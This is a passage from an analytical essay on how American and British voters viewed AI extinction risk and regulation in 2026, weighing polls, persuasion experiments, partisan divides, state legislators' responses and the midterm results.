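| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No regulation | 63% |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Opposing an immediate pause | Just under two thirds |

The AI Policy Institute's two figures are the most useful because they come from the same voters. These voters favored a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than existing ones over no regulation, with 63% in support, but they favored guardrails over the ban by 66% to 21%. Sanders could quote the 63% to support his pause and Londoño could quote the 21% to oppose it, but either would mislead his audience by leaving out the other result. Together, the results look more like support for compulsory testing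 of the kind Hawley and Blumenthal propose. In another of the institute's questions, 65% preferred a required government review of advanced models to a voluntary one.

Large majorities have chosen caution when pollsters asked them to weigh it against staying ahead in AI, although Trump argues that caution would hand the lead to China. Quinnipiac found in September that 81% thought safety more important than staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14% thought the reverse, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). Reuters/Ipsos found that 73% favoured safe and responsible development and 23% favoured staying ahead of the world. The preference predates the warnings of 2026. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported in December 2025 that eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach over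 rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

These questions make caution an easy choice, since hardly anyone objects to "safely and responsibly". Pollsters could make the choice harder by asking whether people would still want to slow down if they knew that China would then build the most powerful system. Voters polled by the AI Policy Institute might have hesitated, since by 71% to 17% they put keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and preserving the country's strategic advantage above giving developers the freedom to innovate.

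### Neither the companies nor the parties

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Yet about half of those in Politico's poll believed that AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Many people apparently believe these executives' warnings more than their reassurances, as Sanders does when he quotes Musk.

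When Fox News asked in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 61% chose some part of government (26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president). The technology industry was the most common single answer at 28%, which seems to contradict this distrust, but Fox had split government into three answers. The combined 61% is close to the 62% who preferred government-led to company-led standards in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

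Voters haven't decided which party should govern AI. An ABC poll found that 26% trusted Democrats more on AI, 19% trusted Republicans more and 49% trusted neither, according to The Pulse of NH. In April the parties had been about even. Two thirds of adults, including 54% of Republicans, thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, and two thirds disapproved of how Trump was handling it. Democrats had gained surprisingly little from this dissatisfaction. The Annenberg Public Policy Center quotes Matthew Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, as saying the public "is waiting to see what politicians will do" and that either party could benefit by convincing people it has the right approach.

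### Few voters put AI first

Whether AI wins or loses votes for a legislator depends on how important voters consider the issue, as well as on their opinions about it. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but still didn't name AI.

Subtracting that quarter from the 27% who thought extinction likely leaves about 2% of voters who thought so and also put AI in their top two. So most of the 6% who put AI in their top two did not think it likely to end humanity. They may have worried about jobs or their children instead.

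The claim in the title of Jain's article that these voters "don't care" is too strong. Each voter could list only two issues, and someone who worries about AI may worry more about rent and a sick parent. When pollsters ask about AI alone, voters can call it urgent without giving up another priority. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported that 77% of voters in a Fox News poll that May called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation.

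Other surveys suggest which AI fears are strongest. Chapman University in California ranks Americans' fears, and in its 2026 survey AI appeared in the top ten for the first time. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reports that AI harming the political process came third and AI hurting the economy seventh. Corrupt officials came first, as they do every year. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press about its poll, mentioned the robots in The Terminator but said his main concern was losing his job to a self-driving truck (Los Angeles Times).

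The Argument's 6% predates the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, so it may now be too low. No pollster seems to have published a comparable figure since September. The nearest is a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 69% of Americans said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown, but that figure doesn't measure how many would vote on the issue. Some voters may also act on their feelings about AI through a local fight over a data centre without ever naming AI as an issue.

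Jain expects AI to suddenly matter more to voters if the harm becomes visible. He compares it to abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that the equivalent event for AI would be a crisis.

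## Whether politicians' warnings change minds

Jain expects an event to make AI matter to voters. Politicians who warn about AI hope their words can help do the same. For that to happen, a warning has to either influence legislators directly or change what citizens think, in which case the alarmed public then has to influence politicians who ignored the warning. Each of these three effects could occur without the others.

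Polls can't show whether a politician's warning changed people's minds, because they record what people think and not why. Researchers would need to know what the same people would have thought without the warning. Nobody can observe that, so researchers randomly assign some people to receive the warning and others to a comparison group, then ask everyone the same questions. If the two groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the warning caused the difference.

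### What a frightening headline does

The best evidence of this kind comes from three experiments that two political scientists in Zurich ran in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

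Participants who read the existential headlines rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such catastrophes than the control group did. On a scale from 1 to 5, their ratings were 0.28 points higher in the February experiment and 0.25 points higher in June. The June experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31 points. After correcting for the number of hypotheses they were testing, Hoes and Gilardi could not rule out chance as the explanation for that 0.31-point increase.

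Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the distraction argument, which Swoboda and colleagues had examined philosophically. If it holds for individuals, people who have just read about extinction should care less about present harms. In the February experiment, readers of the extinction headlines instead rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing present harms, though the June experiment did not clearly confirm this. One result from May did favour the distraction argument, as readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction, and the larger June experiment found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right. In June, participants also thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential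 ones, whichever headlines they had read.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts this as evidence against distraction in individuals. It adds that talk of extinction might still affect institutions by changing what governments fund or what regulators look at. An experiment on newspaper readers can't test the critics' strongest point, which was about Congress's limited working days.

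Hoes and Gilardi's study also can't show what effect a senator's speech would have, because its headlines carried no party label. They define the existential story as one about AI escaping human control, so a warning about engineered pathogens might have a different effect.

Longer texts seem to have a larger effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 97 Americans before and after they read excerpts from three articles on AI's dangers, including a passage that likened its power to that of nuclear weapons. The questions covered, for instance, whether people might become unable to turn off advanced systems, and participants' views shifted substantially. Hou and colleagues included the frightening text mainly to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all. Their main experiment, with 718 other people,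 found that describing AI in human terms, such as "how they think", made little or no difference. Critics who object when politicians say AI "thinks" or "wants" may therefore be worrying about the wrong thing, although that experiment used neutral explainers that participants read only once.

A shift in opinion is much harder to interpret without a comparison group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of the audience at a Harvard book talk on AI and existential risk, which included a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards, and people who had known least about the subject moved most. But the audience had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison audience that heard a talk on another subject. Some people may have been persuaded, while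 others may have given the answer they thought was expected.

### Which warnings work on whom

Separating the effect of an elite cue from that of a frame would require an experiment that gives everyone the same warning but randomly varies the party of the politician delivering it. Nobody seems to have published one on AI. Most of the closest evidence comes from campaigners and firms that test messages for clients, and it is weaker.

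Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August in which conservatives and liberals registered their reactions as they listened to a script. In July they heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced this appeal with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants hadn't heard of. The story persuaded both groups and horrified many participants.

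If Engagious is right, a politician who quotes company heads, as Sanders often does, is using an argument that persuades mostly his own side. But the firm changed other parts of the script when it added the Hugging Face story. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing, and it included an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood. No group heard a script with only the Hugging Face story added, so any of these changes might have helped.

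The July groups also supported all six policies that Engagious put to them, including government testing, incident reports and a kill switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A politician who wants only those measures may not need to warn of catastrophe to win support for them.

The campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that concern rises when a message is about nearby harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships or poor mental health. They say that talk of extinction has not produced lasting mobilisation. Benford found something similar among campaigners against nuclear weapons. The Hugging Face story may have worked in the focus groups because it made a distant danger concrete.

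One survey, the Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, did use a politician's own words. Voters agreed more strongly with statements by Hawley and Pope Leo XIV than with one by Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI. The institute had an interest in this result because it wants AI companies held liable for harm. The three statements also differed in content, so it is impossible to tell whether voters preferred the speaker or the statement.

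The China argument has had a somewhat fairer test. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports an April poll of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research. A majority preferred stricter regulation even when the question warned that the United States might lose its lead to China, which is a harder choice than most pollsters offer. But respondents read the argument only once, in a questionnaire, which is very different from hearing it from a president for months.

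Trump can strongly influence his supporters on other subjects. Particle's *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* summarises a randomised experiment by Politico and Public First in which the median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill he endorsed. His endorsement could presumably also affect what his supporters think of AI.

Non-experimental surveys give mixed evidence on whether party cues shape people's views on AI. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the Democrats in the United States and the Greens in Germany were more in favor than others of moderating AI output, for example to make it safer or less biased. The paper attributes this partly to signals from party leaders. But people also choose parties that share their values, so the same pattern could appear without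 any influence from leaders. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that views on regulation depended heavily on whether people thought the European Union's existing rules went far enough, and did not simply follow party cues.

### Why liberals became more worried

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows the clearest sign of a political divide. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried that AI might wipe out humanity. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives did.

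Trump's "hoax" posts are very unlikely to have held conservatives back in YouGov's poll. He wrote them on September 14, and YouGov had published its figures by September 15. Polls usually take several days to conduct and write up, so YouGov had almost certainly finished its interviews before he posted.

Other polls help date the divide. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* is from the previous winter. The Politico poll taken after Coxon's resignation overlapped with the posts, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down its results by 2024 vote. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) came a few days after the posts.

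| Poll | When | What people had to judge | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2023 | Concern about AI ending humanity | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives |
| YouGov | February–March 2026 | Concern about any technology ending the human race | 46% of Democrats | 37% of Republicans |
| YouGov | By September 15, 2026 | Concern about AI ending humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives |
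| Politico, in The Blaze | September 13–15, 2026 | AI's destruction of humanity a significant risk or almost certain | 43% of Harris voters | 34% of Trump voters |
| YouGov | September 18–21, 2026 | Whether AI's risks are "very serious" | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans |

The gap is widest in the poll taken after the posts. But that poll asked about AI's risks in general, and Democrats and Republicans don't exactly match liberals and conservatives. To measure the posts' effect, a pollster would have had to ask the same question just before and just after them. Even then, Amodei's essay, which came out two days before the posts, would have made the result harder to interpret.

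It is more plausible that voters gradually took cues from their party's leaders. Trump has favoured rapid AI development since he returned to office in January 2025, and Vance argued for it in Paris the following month. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that Democrats and Republicans had held similar views of AI companies in 2024, and that Democrats had since become more hostile and Republicans friendlier.

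Conservatives' fear of extinction barely changed, though one might expect it to fall if they were taking their opinion from Trump. Perhaps the warnings raised it while Trump lowered it. Or liberals may have grown suspicious of AI because he embraced it. Conservatives were also hearing more than one message, since Hawley was demanding safeguards and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, spoke at the same "Pro-Human AI Assembly" as Sanders, according to Roll Call.

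The most obvious alternatives to party cues as an explanation for the divergence are the incidents, the companies' own warnings and the news coverage of both. Americans of every party lived through the same incidents, so the incidents can explain the divergence only if liberals heard more about them or took them more seriously. Liberals in the Engagious groups were more willing to believe the executives, which suggests one way this could happen. News outlets with different audiences may also have covered the warnings differently.

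The timing of the rise doesn't help us choose between these explanations. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late-2024 survey in which 36% of all adults were concerned that AI would end the human race. That is lower than either group's 2023 figure, which suggests that most of the rise among liberals came in 2025 and 2026. Trump's second term and the worst incidents both fall in those years. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a group that studies how people reason, still found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI, though it asked about many worries besides extinction.

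Despite disagreement about the danger, majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. The overall figure was 65% in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026. The parties differ more over a pause, which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters supported in Politico's poll.

Trump's cues presumably carry less weight in Britain, but YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found growing worry there too, in the week of the September warnings. This is some evidence that American party politics doesn't fully explain the trend, although British worry may have been rising anyway.

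Almost one in four Britons told the polling firm Opinium that they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. People are poor judges of why they do things, so usage records would be better evidence. Opinium's Priya Minhas attributed the change to warnings from people inside the AI industry. If she is right, politicians were mostly repeating those warnings.

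The share of US respondents who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, The Straits Times reported, but a change that small could be chance. If warnings had a large immediate effect on that opinion, it should have been easier to see in a month that brought Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and dozens of alarmed statements from Congress.

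### What moves legislators

There is also one good experiment on how legislators respond to messages about AI. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. They randomly sent each office one of six emails. Some contained a story, some contained expert information with fact sheets, and some, for comparison, only described the think tank. Each type came in two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics. Schiff and Schiff then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked a link or signed up for a webinar.

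Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the comparison emails, and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 10 of every 100 offices had responded to the comparison emails, about 13 would have responded to either of the others. The difference between stories and expertise was too small to matter, which is surprising for such a technical subject. The email about ethics did as well as the one about competition, and Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, report that this was true in both parties.

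The result fits what happened in September 2026, when Congress reacted more strongly to one man's resignation than to OpenAI's technical report. But it does not show that warnings of catastrophe change laws, since a legislator can open a fact sheet without committing to anything. One of the stories was about rivalry with China, and the other was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a faulty facial recognition match. No email mentioned extinction or pathogens, and all were sent before ChatGPT existed.

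Once legislators pay attention, their response may depend on the remedy. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff combined case studies of early AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois with a survey of 129 state legislators, only about 2% of those invited. They found that early bills won support from both parties partly because neither party owned the issue, so sponsors could attach AI to the least contentious policy area. Agreement became harder as AI got tied to subjects the parties already fought over and as stronger proposals replaced mild ones.

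Jacobson and her colleagues' account fits the bills in Congress quite well, though they did not study catastrophic risk. Cotton and Klobuchar tied the pathogen danger to national security and asked for checks on DNA orders. Sanders tied loss of control to the power of billionaires and asked for a pause and a new federal department. A Republican could find both dangers equally frightening and still support only the Cotton-Klobuchar bill.

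*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that local officials' support for regulating AI rose significantly between 2022 and 2023. Republicans were less supportive in both years, but by 2023 most of them favoured regulation too. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction in May 2023. Every official lived through this period, so the surveys have no comparison group that missed the warnings and cannot show whether the warnings changed minds.

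In September 2026, members of Congress changed what they said within a day of Coxon's post, and people close to Cruz's negotiations on a safety bill said the resignation had largely prompted the negotiations. But several senators told Roll Call that Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch a week later.

### Whether the public moves politicians

A warning could still work indirectly, if it alarms voters and they put pressure on their representatives. Schiff, in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, analysed how the public and federal policymakers talked about AI, and found that changes in the public's talk generally came before changes in the policymakers'. But when he looked at particular ways of discussing AI, he found that the public influenced policymakers only when it talked about economics, and not when it talked about ethics.

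If the public takes up an issue before politicians do, that doesn't prove the public influenced them, because both may be responding to a news story that reached the public first. Still, if Schiff's pattern holds, politicians are more likely to listen to voters who complain about electricity bills than to voters who fear extinction.

*How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, found that state legislators respond both to their constituents and to national politicians, and most strongly to politically engaged partisans. The study wasn't about AI, but it suggests that the 6% of voters who put AI among their top two issues could have more influence than their number implies, if they are also the ones who attend meetings.

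### AI in the midterm elections

The November 2026 midterms were the first national test of this pressure since the summer's incidents. Donors committed large sums to influence AI policy. Leading the Future, the industry-backed fund that attacked the RAISE Act, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, the act's sponsor, when he ran for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards and is unrelated to the London pollster Public First.

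These sums are a poor guide to what voters thought, because they reflect what donors wanted. A fund that opposes a candidate because of his AI law can run advertisements about anything. Funds also tend to back candidates who would have won anyway, so a long list of victories would not show that the money or the issue decided those races.

*Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers and that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona then called for a pause, federal regulation and a ban on superintelligence. Sanders went further in his speech of December 2, claiming that voters had responded well "in every part of this country" to policies opposing the advance of AI (quoted in Phillips, 2026).

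The national result can't support that claim. The president's party nearly always loses House seats in a midterm, so the result could have been the same if no voter had thought about AI. Better evidence would compare Democrats who campaigned against AI with Democrats in similar districts who didn't. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because candidates choose to raise an issue where they already expect it to be popular.

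Sanders's best evidence is a set of local votes on data centres. Landes reports that roughly 45 measures on data centres were on ballots around the country and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. These figures are third-hand, since Landes took them from Tom's Hardware, which cited someone else's tracking. They also don't give a success rate for restrictive measures, because some of the other dozen may have been proposals to welcome data centres. In that case, voters approved more than three quarters of the restrictive ones.

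Landes says the voters' main concerns were utility bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* likewise treats fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as "two distinct channels of opposition". Sanders has a reason to combine them, because he proposed a ban on new data centres partly to give the country time to make AI safe. But someone who votes against a noisy data centre near her home may be content to use a chatbot that runs in the next county.

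The votes also took place only where somebody had proposed a measure, presumably where many people were already angry, so they are weak evidence about "every part" of the country. To find out whether fear of AI added to the opposition over noise and bills, a researcher would want to know how the same towns would have voted on an equally loud warehouse.
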